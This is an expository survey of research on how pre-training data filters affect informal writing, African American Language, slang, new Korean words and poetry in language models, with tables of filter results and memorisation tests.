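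Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, but each effect was small. A doubling of local home values went with a rise of only about 1 point, and all the social factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored equally well, so the scores did not reflect accuracy. They did not reflect literary reputation either. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays tended to score below fiction and non-fiction, and even below amateur fan fiction.

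Results depend on the reference set. In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues scored pages with a classifier of the type used for Llama 1, trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 21% of blog pages, a larger share than for any other topic. A classifier trained on Wikipedia itself gave high scores to pages from musicians and film-makers, but low scores to pages from people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama". These scores reflect subject as much as style. A musician's website may score high because Wikipedia has many articles about music, while the lyrics on it score low.

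*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that filters based on Wikipedia will keep mostly neutral, third-person Standard American English. This is reasonable, but the results for AAL below suggest that a text's subject matter can affect whether it is kept more than its style or dialect does.

### Perplexity thresholds

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token, and pre-training lowers this average. To filter by perplexity, developers usually score every page with a small model that was trained on Wikipedia and predicts each word from the four before it. They typically keep the third or two thirds of pages with the lowest perplexity.

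A few unusual words can greatly raise a sentence's perplexity. If the Wikipedia model assigns every word of a 20-word sentence a probability of 1 in 100, the sentence's perplexity is 100. If five of the words are instead slang spellings with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises to about 560. Original metaphors and wordplay should raise it too.

Filtering by perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia can give quite different results from filtering with a classifier trained on the same text. Lucy and colleagues ranked 50 topics by their average score under each filter. The ranking by Wikipedia perplexity had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking by the fastText language identifier, but only 0.38 with the ranking by the Wikipedia classifier. A developer who says only that a corpus was "filtered for similarity to Wikipedia" has therefore left out an important detail, which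 is whether the filter used perplexity or a classifier.

### Length, punctuation and duplicates

Rules about length and punctuation do not involve a model, so their effects are easier to predict. C4 excludes pages with fewer than five sentences, and lines that have fewer than three words or do not end in a full stop or similar mark. The line rule removes chat messages that end in an emoji, and it removes most verse because poets often break a line in the middle of a sentence. In a common edition of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", only the first and last of the 14 lines would remain. A page containing only the poem would then have two sentences, so it would be excluded too.

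Songs with a chorus can fail repetition rules. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied only such rules to a multilingual crawl and removed 55% of all tokens. They did not report how much of the removed text was lyrics.

Casual prose survives some filters better than commercial text. The Gopher rules removed 19% of the blog pages in *AboutMe*, but 47% of those from fashion shops. They also removed more of organisations' pages (28.3%) than of individuals' (25.9%), although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and to use fewer of the required common words. However, people who write "about" pages probably maintain websites, and they may write quite differently from people who post single lines on forums.

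Duplicate removal is the least studied step. A program computes a fingerprint of each document or passage, compares the fingerprints, and keeps one copy of each match. Neither *AboutMe* nor *Data Caricatures* tested this step, so its effect on informal text is unknown. People copy lyrics and memes more than conversation, so removing duplicates probably reduces the total amount of informal text but increases the share of it that is spontaneous.

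### African American Language in twelve open corpora

Deas and colleagues used the same labelling program to search 12 open corpora for AAL. They scanned eight in full and took samples of about 250 gigabytes from the four largest. Documents labelled as AAL made up less than 0.2% of every corpus. Results for seven of the corpora are below.

| Corpus | Main selection method | AAL-labelled documents |
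|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Little filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Rules | 0.12% |
| C4 | Rules and a blocklist | 0.08% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and a quality classifier | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | Classifier based on Wikipedia's references | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier for educational value | 0.0009% |

Corpora filtered with quality classifiers have the smallest shares of AAL-labelled documents. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier scored highly for educational value. Comparing the two corpora shows that an AAL-labelled document was only about one thirtieth as likely as any other to pass that classifier, but about two thirds as likely to pass C4's blocklist. The first estimate is rough because the FineWeb figure comes from a sample. Still, quality classifiers probably account for much more of the loss than the better-known blocklist.

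These percentages need a large correction. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the labelled texts from C4. They found AAL features in 45% of the texts to which the program had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9, so the program was least reliable when it gave the highest probabilities. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or artists' names such as Lil Wayne, which a program that looks only at vocabulary easily mistakes for AAL.

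The annotators also judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not seem to be written by a human. The rest included advertisements in which companies imitated AAL and forum posts in which users exaggerated it. Together, the two findings imply that only about one in five labelled documents was likely to be AAL written by a native speaker. This estimate covers only the roughly 60,000 documents with an AAL probability of 0.5 or more. The annotators did not check the other 220,000, which were labelled AAL because it was the most likely of four options.

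Song lyrics further distort the sample. About 12% of the AAL-labelled documents in C4 shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a minimum because their lyrics collection was incomplete and they could not match altered spellings. A model trained on such a corpus may learn how rappers write songs but not how AAL speakers talk to a chatbot. The annotators also judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 to be inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% to be stereotyping, although they rarely agreed on which ones.

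Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. Half of the documents were labelled AAL and half White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and used, for example, on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL documents. These included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and language models asked to grade text.

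That is good evidence of a general pattern, but it probably overstates how much dialect itself matters. The team used documents that the program had given a probability of at least 0.8, the range in which annotators had found the fewest AAL features in C4. Some filters may rightly have been removing lists of keywords. The AAL documents were also shorter, averaging about 510 words against 785, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that short texts score lower.

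Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference set. Subject matter may explain this. Lucy and colleagues found that such a classifier favours pages about music and film. Deas and colleagues could categorise the websites of only a few AAL-labelled documents, but most of those came from entertainment sites. If subject matter is the reason, these classifiers keep text about Black musicians without scoring the dialect itself any higher than other filters do.

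In a separate test, Deas and colleagues compared how the 16 filters treated AAL from conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven filters were most likely to keep the transcripts, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so the team suggests that the choice of sources may affect AAL's share of a corpus more than filtering does. Even if every filter were fair, a corpus made from web pages would still contain little everyday AAL speech.

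None of these studies covers the corpora behind the most widely used models. Deas and colleagues name GPT-4o and Llama 3 among those whose data they could not examine. Lucy and colleagues note that they tested each filter alone, whereas developers run several in sequence. If two filters remove the same pages, the combined loss is smaller than the sum of their separate losses. Filtering is unlikely to be the whole explanation for models' weak AAL, because Yang (2026) found in *The Dialect Tax* that disadvantages for dialects also arise in tokenization, training and the models that score answers during post-training.

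### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter. Gururangan and colleagues, who criticise the practice, note that much of the web consists of repeated boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech. C4's blocklist also partly worked as intended, since the annotators considered many of the AAL texts it removed inappropriate or stereotyping.

Filtering also raises benchmark scores. Wettig and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text. Average scores across nine benchmarks were 51.6% with rules and duplicate removal alone, 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 55.1% with the DCLM classifier. Nait Saada and colleagues selected the best-scoring 20% of a web corpus, then used that selection as the reference set for a second, stricter round. A model trained on the first selection answered 50.1% of questions correctly, compared with 53.8%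 for one trained on the second. For languages with less text, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeated training on a small, carefully filtered German corpus was better than a single pass over a larger one.

These benchmarks all measure knowledge, reasoning or similar skills, so the gains do not show how filtering affects a model's command of slang or verse. Developers may also be able to get these gains without removing whole kinds of writing. Wettig and colleagues reproduced up to 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's benefit just by matching the mix of topics and formats it selected. Setting the mix first and then using the classifier to choose the best pages of each kind raised the average score from 54.2% to 56.2%. They chose their mix to suit benchmarks, but a developer could use the same method to reserve a share for forums and fiction and filter spam out of that share.

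Mohri and colleagues question whether large models need filtering. They trained models of various sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when training used little compute, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it after enough passes through the data. The team estimates that unfiltered text could also give the best results for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens if training used around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, far more than current training runs use. The test texts included educational web pages, so the unfiltered data gave better results even on the kind of writing that many filters are designed to favour.

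## What tests of slang and new words leave unexplained

Studies of filtering measure what happens to informal text on its way into a corpus. Tests of finished models measure only the end result.

### Recognising slang

Sun and colleagues cite a finding that early language models, such as Google's BERT, gave slang words much lower probabilities than plain words with the same meaning. In 2024 they tested newer models on sentences from 100 American and British films. The models had to tell sentences with slang, such as "that jacket is blazing", from sentences without it, such as "that jacket is excellent". GPT-4 scored 84.4 out of 100 without special training, on a measure that counts both missed slang and false alarms. After the team trained them on the same labelled examples, GPT-3.5 scored 90.1 and RoBERTa, a much smaller model of BERT's type, scored 84.2. GPT-4's score fell to 64.1 when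 it had to mark the exact slang word, partly because the GPT models often failed to follow the required answer format.

These scores show that GPT-4 could recognise slang, but they don't show how it learned to. GPT-4 differs from RoBERTa in size, training data and post-training, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these differences. The subtitles also came from a public collection, so OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on the same sentences, though without the team's slang labels.

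Sun and colleagues also compared the probability of each slang word with that of its plain equivalent in the same sentence. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 all gave American slang relatively higher probabilities than British slang, but in the detection task most models detected British slang more reliably. The team attributes this to American slang being more common in the training data, so that the models treat it as ordinary vocabulary and flag the rarer British words. On the 32 test sentences that allowed a direct check, models were less likely to detect slang words to which they gave higher probabilities, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.46.

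If this explanation is right, adding slang to a corpus could lower a model's detection score, so the score is a poor measure of how much slang the model has seen. But the team could not count American and British slang in GPT-3's data, and the British films may simply have used more unusual expressions. They also could not repeat the comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI had stopped providing the necessary probabilities.

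### Inventing slang

Wu and Sun instead tested how models produce slang, comparing 58,197 usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. In some runs the model generated its own meanings, and in others it had to express a meaning from the dictionary.

The human dictionary was fairly evenly divided between new words and new senses of existing words, but both models strongly preferred new words. When GPT-4o could choose freely, all but a handful of its 1,000 usages were coinages. (The paper gives the number of coinages as three, which contradicts its conclusion and is probably an error for three reuses.) GPT-4o reused existing words more often when it had to express a dictionary meaning, but still much less often than people did. The words most typical of the human definitions concerned sex, money and other people, while GPT-4o's included "energy",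 "playful", "laughter" and "smile".

Wu and Sun suggest, but did not test, that post-training steered the models away from offensive subjects and toward positive ones. This is plausible because developers train assistants to avoid offensive language, but filtering the pre-training data could produce the same pattern. Blocklists remove a lot of taboo slang, so a larger share of the remaining pages would be articles that explain slang politely to outsiders. Such articles may well favour new words, because "rizz" makes a better headline than a new sense of "ate". A model trained on these pages could associate slang with cheerful coinages before any post-training. The shift in subjects follows fairly directly from how blocklists work, but the link to coinages is more speculative.

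The prompts are another possible cause. Wu and Sun told each model that it was a "creative slang dictionary generator" and asked for "novel" slang, which may have encouraged new words. A Korean experiment shows how much such wording can matter. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) had four copies of a model chat about something that had no name yet, then checked whether they had agreed on one. With only the topic to discuss, 8–24% of groups agreed. Giving the copies characters and a social setting raised this to 38–84%, and adding a neutral sentence about how Korean forms new words raised it to 88–94%. The sentence also affected the kind of word chosen, as abbreviations made up 32% of the names after the neutral version and 44% after a version that mentioned only ways of shortening words.

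Some of the difference between human and machine slang could also come from using a dictionary as the human sample. A slang dictionary contains expressions that somebody thought worth recording, often because other people had adopted them, whereas the models' lists contain first attempts. People may coin many words that nobody repeats, and a dictionary is less likely to include those.

Another of Wu and Sun's experiments makes post-training a more credible cause. When they trained Llama-3-8B further on about 800 of GPT-4o's coinages, the average number of meaningful parts in its new words rose from 1.70 to about 2.0, close to the human average of 2.03. Similar training on a mixture of coinages and reuses barely changed how often it picked the right definition from four options (91.0% before, 91.4% after). A small amount of later training can therefore change the slang a model produces without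 much effect on the slang it understands. The experiment does not show that OpenAI's or Meta's own post-training had this effect. Such an effect also cannot explain everything by itself, because Llama's coinages were simpler than human ones before the extra training, while GPT-4o's were more complex, with 2.4 to 2.6 parts on average.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by showing the Llama-3-8B base model a few dictionary entries and letting it continue the list. If the new entries were already unusually cheerful, post-training could not be the whole cause, though filtering and scarcity would both remain possible causes.

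### Memorised sentences and correct definitions

If models learned a community's slang from its writing, those that had memorised more of that writing should define the slang better. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) reports evidence on both memorisation and the quality of definitions. Its dataset, SLANG-Q, contains 1,024 sentences with slang and identity terms from LGBTQIA+ communities, such as "slay", "closeted" and "enby". The sentences come from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, but the reference definitions come from other sources.

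The researchers first tested whether four models had memorised 100 of the sentences by asking each model to pick the original from among reworded copies. They then asked each model to define the terms. The simplest prompt contained only the term and a request to act as a language expert. The most helpful prompt added an example sentence and the information that the term was queer slang.

Two automatic measures compared the answers with the reference definitions. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words' meanings in context, so synonyms can raise the score.

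| Model | Sentences memorised (estimate) | ROUGE-L, term only | ROUGE-L, most help | BERTScore, term only | BERTScore, most help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57–62% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11–17% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11–15% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Claude had apparently memorised more than half of the sentences and Qwen none, yet their definitions scored almost the same. Denitto and Savoldi conclude that the models have broadly similar knowledge of queer slang. The automatic scores alone are too weak to support this conclusion. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 to rewrite the reference definitions without changing their meaning, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.63 for the longest versions and 0.39 for the shortest. Length alone changed the scores much more than the choice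 of model did.

BERTScore has the opposite problem, because it barely changes when more answers are correct. In a hand check of 200 answers (50 from each of two models in each of the two versions of the task), Claude's share of correct definitions rose from 70% with the term alone to 100% with the most help, but its average BERTScore rose only from 0.85 to 0.86. Two models with the same BERTScore could therefore differ greatly in how much slang they know.

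The hand check is better evidence about exposure, though it covers only Claude and Llama 4. Given only the term, Claude defined 35 of 50 correctly and Llama 4 defined 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude had memorised roughly four times as many sentences as Llama 4, so memorising sentences seems to have helped little with recalling definitions. With the most help, Claude defined all 50 correctly and Llama 4 defined 45. Denitto and Savoldi did not check Qwen's answers by hand, so the comparison between the models that memorised the most and the least still depends on the automatic scores.

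The quiz tests exact memory of particular sentences, so Qwen's 0% does not mean that its developer excluded this kind of slang. A model can learn "slay" from many other texts. Claude's result doesn't prove that Anthropic collected Urban Dictionary either, since other researchers had already republished the sentences in a public dataset. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes a similar limit for general language tests. Its search for the test questions covered only an open corpus and could detect only exact copies. The paper treats the lack of a link between exposure and performance as evidence that memorisation was not the main explanation, but not as proof that the models had never seen the questions.

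The wrong answers also have more than one explanation. Asked about "fruity" without context, Claude gave the everyday senses and missed the slang one. That was a reasonable answer, and Claude may have learned the slang sense too. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" without context, but both worked out its meaning from the example sentence. The hand check compared answers given without help to answers given with both a hint and a sentence, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from recalling the right sense and how much from working out an unfamiliar one.

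SLANG-Q also leaves out much of the slang that training-data filters are most likely to remove, because Denitto and Savoldi discarded 327 sentences as vulgar or harmful. If a developer filtered a model's training data with a strict blocklist, the model might do well on the remaining sentences but badly on the discarded ones.

### Korean words before and after a cutoff

Words that can be dated allow a more direct test of exposure, because a corpus cannot contain a word that nobody had yet used. Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 new Korean words from news, chat, video comments and other sources, and dated each by its earliest known use. They asked 21 models to define words from 2020 onward and separated the results by each model's training cutoff. Another model judged the answers, counting only a full match with the reference definition as correct. It agreed with a human expert 89% of the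 time on whether an answer fully matched.

The 13 commercial models defined 34.7% of the words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of the later ones. The eight open-weight models defined 11.1% and 1.1%, respectively. This is good evidence that training data affects which words a model knows, but older words are also easier for other reasons. Words at least five years old at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of 14 documents in the team's collection, compared with six for words no more than a year old. Older words had an advantage even after the team allowed for the number of mentions. But the collection is only a substitute for the models' undisclosed corpora, so this remaining advantage may partly reflect mentions that the collection missed.

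A model may be unable to define a word even if the word appeared before the model's cutoff. Five of the models that Kim and colleagues examined more closely defined only 13–30% of the words from their own cutoff year. In the first months after somebody coins a word, few people have written about it, so even a complete copy of the web would contain few examples of it.

For nine of the 21 models, Kim and colleagues found no published cutoff and used the month of release instead. Developers finish collecting data before they release a model, so some words counted as "before the cutoff" may have appeared too late to be in the training data. This can lower a model's score on the older words, and outsiders can't tell by how much without the real cutoff date.

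The commercial models defined 37% of words for institutional matters, 32% of those for popular culture and 27% of colloquial words. The way people form slang accounts for some of this difference, because half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations, which hide the words they come from. Among words whose parts make the meaning clear, GPT-4o defined 39% of the colloquial words and 30% of the institutional ones, though GPT-5 defined 59% and 74%. A low average score for slang is therefore not enough to show that a corpus lacked it or that filters had removed it.

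The test also covers only new forms, because new senses of existing words are hard to date. It would include a Korean equivalent of "lambortini" but not of "ate" used as praise for a DJ.

### Recalling and inferring a meaning

A model can either recall a word's meaning, having learned the word during training so that it can define it without help, or infer the meaning from the word's parts or the surrounding text. Many tests of slang allow both, but only recall requires that the corpus contained the word.

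Kim and colleagues repeated the definition task with one example sentence for each word. In another task, the model chose the missing word in a sentence from four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for words from before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Word alone | With one sentence | Choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1 / 7.1 | 45.2 / 31.6 | 90.5 / 84.4 |
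| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 | 98.3 / 94.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 22.5 / 3.3 | 35.5 / 19.5 | 71.5 / 45.3 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1.2 / 0.0 | 29.2 / 9.5 | 81.2 / 58.1 |
| EXAONE 4.5 33B | 17.8 / 1.7 | 42.2 / 22.0 | 80.9 / 55.6 |

GPT-4o correctly defined 7.1% of the later words without context and 31.6% when given one sentence of context. Across the commercial models, one sentence was enough to correctly define 25.8% of the later words that they had failed to define without context, compared with 39.8% of the earlier words. The models may have learned some of those earlier words too weakly to define them without context, but well enough for that learning to help once they had a sentence. The earlier words may also have been easier to work out from context.

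Choosing from four options is easier than defining a word. The commercial models chose correctly for 85.9% of the words they could not define, while guessing would give 25%. A model can sometimes reach the right answer by ruling out the other three, so a high score here is weak evidence that it knows the word.

A second Korean benchmark, *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about examples. Nine models defined 1,785 new words from newspapers, and another model scored the definitions out of 10. The average score rose from 5.9 for the word alone to 7.2 with an example sentence. Scores for the word alone were lower for more recent words, and the example reduced this decline.

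Lee and colleagues point out that most of their models came out after most of the words did, so the cutoff cannot be the only reason for low scores. They suggest that the words are rare in training data, and that differences in the variety of that data may explain why some models were much better than others at identifying a word's specialist field. Neither suggestion can be tested from the scores, because the models also differ in size and post-training.

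Even a correct definition of a word shown without context does not prove that the model saw the word in training. The model may have worked out the meaning from the word's parts. The commercial models defined 19.5% of words from after their cutoffs when the parts made the meaning clear, but only 1.9% when the parts offered little help. A model may also have looked the word up online. GPT-5.6 Sol defined 70% of 53 words from after its cutoff with a search tool and 23% without one. Someone testing a chatbot through its usual website may not know whether it has searched.

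An ordinary test can easily mix recall with inference. If a user pastes in the whole invented forum post from the beginning and the chatbot explains "left no crumbs" correctly, it may have inferred the meaning from signs elsewhere in the post that the night went well. Asking about the phrase alone is a better test of recall. Inference also depends on the corpus, because a model has to understand the surrounding slang to use it as a clue. But it can learn that slang from informal text in general, even if the corpus doesn't contain the phrase being tested.

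### The fall from EXAONE 3.0 to EXAONE 4.0

EXAONE is a family of models from LG AI Research, a South Korean developer. The first version in the table, with 7.8 billion parameters, defined 22.5% of the words from before its cutoff, or about 490 words. EXAONE 4.0 is newer and four times as large, but defined only 1.2%, or about 28 words. The obvious explanation is that LG removed informal Korean from the corpus or gave it less weight. Several other explanations are possible:

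| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Less informal Korean in the corpus | Would fit the fall, but Lee and colleagues found no similar one |
| Release month used as the cutoff | Probably explains less than two percentage points |
| Compression of the model to 4 bits per parameter | EXAONE 4.5 had the same compression and scored 17.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning switched off | Also switched off for EXAONE 4.5 |
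| Ten words per request, in a fixed answer format | Same arrangement with an example sentence, where EXAONE 4.0 scored 29.2% |
| More frequent "don't know" answers | Would fit both the fall and the recovery with an example |

The estimate for the release month comes from the number of words in each test. EXAONE 4.0 has a later release date, so its list of earlier words has 2,327 words instead of 2,173. If it had known 22.5% of the original words and none of the 154 extra ones, it would still have scored 21%.

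Compression and answer format could each have lowered scores somewhat, since a setting that suits one model may not suit another. But neither easily explains why EXAONE 4.0 did so much better when it was given a sentence, because Kim and colleagues used the same compressed model and answer format for both tasks.

The "don't know" answers are a more likely cause of the fall. Kim and colleagues instructed each model to write "don't know" rather than guess when it did not know a word, but counted those answers as wrong. A wrong guess scored no worse than "don't know", so a cautious model could score lower than one that had the same knowledge but guessed more often. An example sentence gives a cautious model a reason to answer. Post-training can change how often a model guesses, so the scores could have fallen without any change to the pre-training data.

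The results from *KoNeoBench* also suggest that EXAONE 4.0 had not forgotten most new words. Without example sentences, it scored 6.07 out of 10 for its definitions, and the older EXAONE 3.5 7.8B scored 6.17. In Kim and colleagues' test, EXAONE 4.0 scored 1.2% and the older model scored 18.4%. The two tests share many words because both draw on the same annual surveys of Korean newspapers. But the comparison is imperfect, because *KoNeoBench* gave partial credit and points for fluency, which a confident wrong answer can earn.

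The Qwen models show a similar but smaller fall. Without an example sentence, Qwen2.5 7B defined 12.0% of the earlier words and the newer Qwen3 8B only 4.0%. With one, the newer model did slightly better, at 29.7% against 26.4%. It too may have become more cautious while getting better at inferring meanings.

Anyone can download EXAONE 4.0, so outsiders can check how much of the fall is due to caution. They could count its "don't know" answers separately, then rerun the test with instructions to guess every time. If the score rose to around 20%, the model would have contained the missing definitions all along. If it stayed near 1%, the model probably did contain fewer of the definitions, and researchers would need information about LG's corpus and training to find out why.

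## What tests of poetry and fiction leave unexplained

An examiner cannot mark a poem right or wrong the way they can mark a definition of a slang word. Readers may admire a line that the model copied, and a search for copied text does not show whether a line is good.

### Four possible sources of one line

Suppose that a chatbot begins a story like this:

> At the end of the day the moon went home without saying a word.

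The model may have memorised the whole sentence from a story in its corpus. It may have joined two familiar phrases, "at the end of the day" and "went home without saying a word", and added only the moon. It may have learned from thousands of poems the general technique of describing things in the sky as if they were people. Or post-training may be responsible, if the developer used sample stories in this style or raters preferred whimsical openings.

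Simple copying cannot explain everything models write. For *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked 12 chat models to narrate a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They invented the scene and kept it off the internet, so the models were very unlikely to have a similar story to copy. Creative-writing students gave GPT-4's five stories an average of 80.2 out of 100 and five student-written stories an average of 70.1. The student-written stories scored higher on originality, at 8.0 out of 10 against GPT-4's 7.6.

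GPT-4 must have learned about Reilly from its training data, but the test cannot show whether it did so from the novel or from reviews and essays about it. The test also cannot rule out that GPT-4 built the new story from many short, familiar phrases.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, devised a measure of this kind of recombination. Their Creativity Index estimates how much of a text somebody could assemble from phrases that already exist in a reference corpus. It is based on L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that are not part of any matching phrase of at least L consecutive words:

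uniq(x, L) = words of x outside every matching phrase of L or more words ÷ all words of x.

The index adds up the results for different minimum lengths:

Creativity Index(x) = uniq(x, 5) + uniq(x, 6) + … + uniq(x, 12).

Lu and colleagues chose this range because L-uniqueness is close to zero for most texts at five words or fewer and close to one at 12 or more. The index can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 8.

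The sentence about the moon has 14 words. Suppose the reference corpus contains "at the end of the day the" (seven words) and "went home without saying a word" (six words), but no other phrase of five or more words from the sentence.

| Minimum phrase length (L) | Words in a matching phrase | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 8 to 12 | 0 | 1.00 each |

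The index is 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.50 + 5.00 = 5.64. At the two shortest lengths, "moon" is the only word that counts as new.

A program could find the matches by looking up every phrase of five or more words, which would take 55 lookups for this sentence. DJ Search, the algorithm that Lu and colleagues wrote, needs 13. It starts with the first five words and keeps adding the next word for as long as the phrase is in the corpus. Here it matches "at the end of the day the" but fails when it adds "moon". It then drops words from the front one at a time, adding a word at the end whenever fewer than five remain. Nothing matches until it reaches "went home without saying a", which it can extend to the end of the sentence.

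DJ Search can skip the other lookups because a phrase missing from the corpus cannot be part of a longer phrase that is present. It needs at most twice as many lookups as there are words, so a 256-word passage needs no more than 512, although it contains almost 32,000 phrases of five or more words.

A second version of the index also counts close paraphrases. It represents each word's meaning as a list of numbers, measures the distance from each word in one phrase to the nearest word in the other, and averages those distances. It does this in both directions, ignoring words such as "the", and accepts a match if the larger average is below a threshold. This is slow, so the program looks for paraphrases only in the documents most similar to the text, and only when it has found no exact match.

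Lu and colleagues compared passages by professional writers and public figures with passages by GPT-3, ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo Instruct, all of which are now old. Each model continued from a human-written opening sentence or line. When the team counted only exact matches, the human texts scored on average 52.2% higher in novels, 31.1% higher in poetry and 115.3% higher in speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference. When the team also counted paraphrases, the gap in novels grew to 102.5%.

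This is good evidence that those models relied on familiar wording more than accomplished writers did. It is much weaker evidence about where the models got that wording, because a common phrase appears in many documents and they could have learned it from any of them. The index also doesn't measure quality, since the same 14 words in random order would almost certainly score the full 8.

The team also compared three models before and after post-training on human preferences. The index fell by an average of 30.1% on exact matches, but by only 8.9% when paraphrases were also counted. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a style that raters liked, which would reduce the variety of their wording more than that of their ideas. If so, a finished model's low score partly results from post-training, and its pre-training corpus may have contained more varied writing than the score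 suggests.

### Phrases missing from the reference corpus

A reference corpus can show how much a model reuses its training data only if it contains all of that data. Lu and colleagues used a version of RedPajama with about 900 million web documents. This is a reasonable substitute for OLMo's training data, which comes from public text. But OpenAI also trains on private data, and a phrase that ChatGPT learned from it can look new.

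Suppose the chatbot learned "went home without saying a word" from a licensed novel, and the phrase is not in the reference corpus. Then only the first seven words of the sentence would match. L-uniqueness would be 0.50 at lengths of five, six and seven, and the index would rise from 5.64 to 6.50, although neither the sentence nor the model had changed.

This error makes closed models look more original than they are, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore doesn't weaken their finding that humans scored higher, and the true gap may be larger. However, the error undermines comparisons between a closed model and an open one, and any claim that a particular line by a closed model is new.

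A search of the reference corpus can also miss a phrase for reasons unrelated to private data. A filter or text extractor that the model's developer did not use may have removed the page that contained it, or the page may be newer than the corpus. An exact search also misses a phrase if the corpus contains only an edition that spells one of the words differently.

GPT-4's training data extended about two years beyond RedPajama, so Lu and colleagues used a different reference corpus for that model. They had small post-trained models from Google, Meta and Mistral continue 150,000 sentences from RedPajama, then searched the resulting text for GPT-4's phrases. They reasoned that models trained on similar web data would repeat similar patterns. By this measure, human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4.

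That result shows that GPT-4 wrote more like other assistants than novelists did. Similar pre-training data could explain the resemblance, but so could similar post-training, since all the models had been post-trained. The 30.3% can't be compared with the earlier 52.2%, because the team added up L-uniqueness only for lengths of five to seven words.

A web corpus can lack much of the text a model was trained on. In a later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recovered passages of 81 copyrighted books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after training the models further. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither of the two web corpora they searched, which total more than eight trillion tokens. Yet 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books, so the models had probably learned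 from complete copies. Someone who searched only the web corpora would have wrongly concluded that most of the passages were new, although the Creativity Index might have found shorter phrases within them.

### Memorised poems

Poems are convenient for testing memorisation because many are short enough for a model to recite in full. D'Souza and Mimno (2023), in *The Chatbot and the Canon*, asked four models for 240 poems by 60 poets. They counted a poem as memorised if the model's version differed from the original by no more than 30% of its length. With the most successful prompt, ChatGPT reproduced 72 poems and Google's PaLM reproduced ten, while two older or smaller models, GPT-2 and Pythia, reproduced none.

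ChatGPT's memory of a poet's work was most closely linked to whether *The Norton Anthology of Poetry* had included that poet in 1983. Race, gender, century and the length of the poet's Wikipedia page were all weaker predictors. But a web crawl alone might contain many copies of these poems, because teachers assign the poets in such anthologies, and students and enthusiasts copy their poems onto websites. The finding therefore does not show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the anthology.

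A model's failure to recite a poem is also poor evidence that it never saw the poem. By July 2023, ChatGPT sometimes cited copyright and refused to produce a poem it had recited before. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with books. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced large amounts of text, while the post-trained version reproduced very little until further training restored most of this ability. Testing only the post-trained model can therefore greatly underestimate what it memorised in pre-training.

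Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, gave GPT-4, a closed model, each poem's title, author and first line and asked for the next five lines. They counted a poem as memorised if any five consecutive words matched the original. By this measure, GPT-4 had memorised 41% of the poems. They also searched for the poems in Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, and found no lines from 57% of them.

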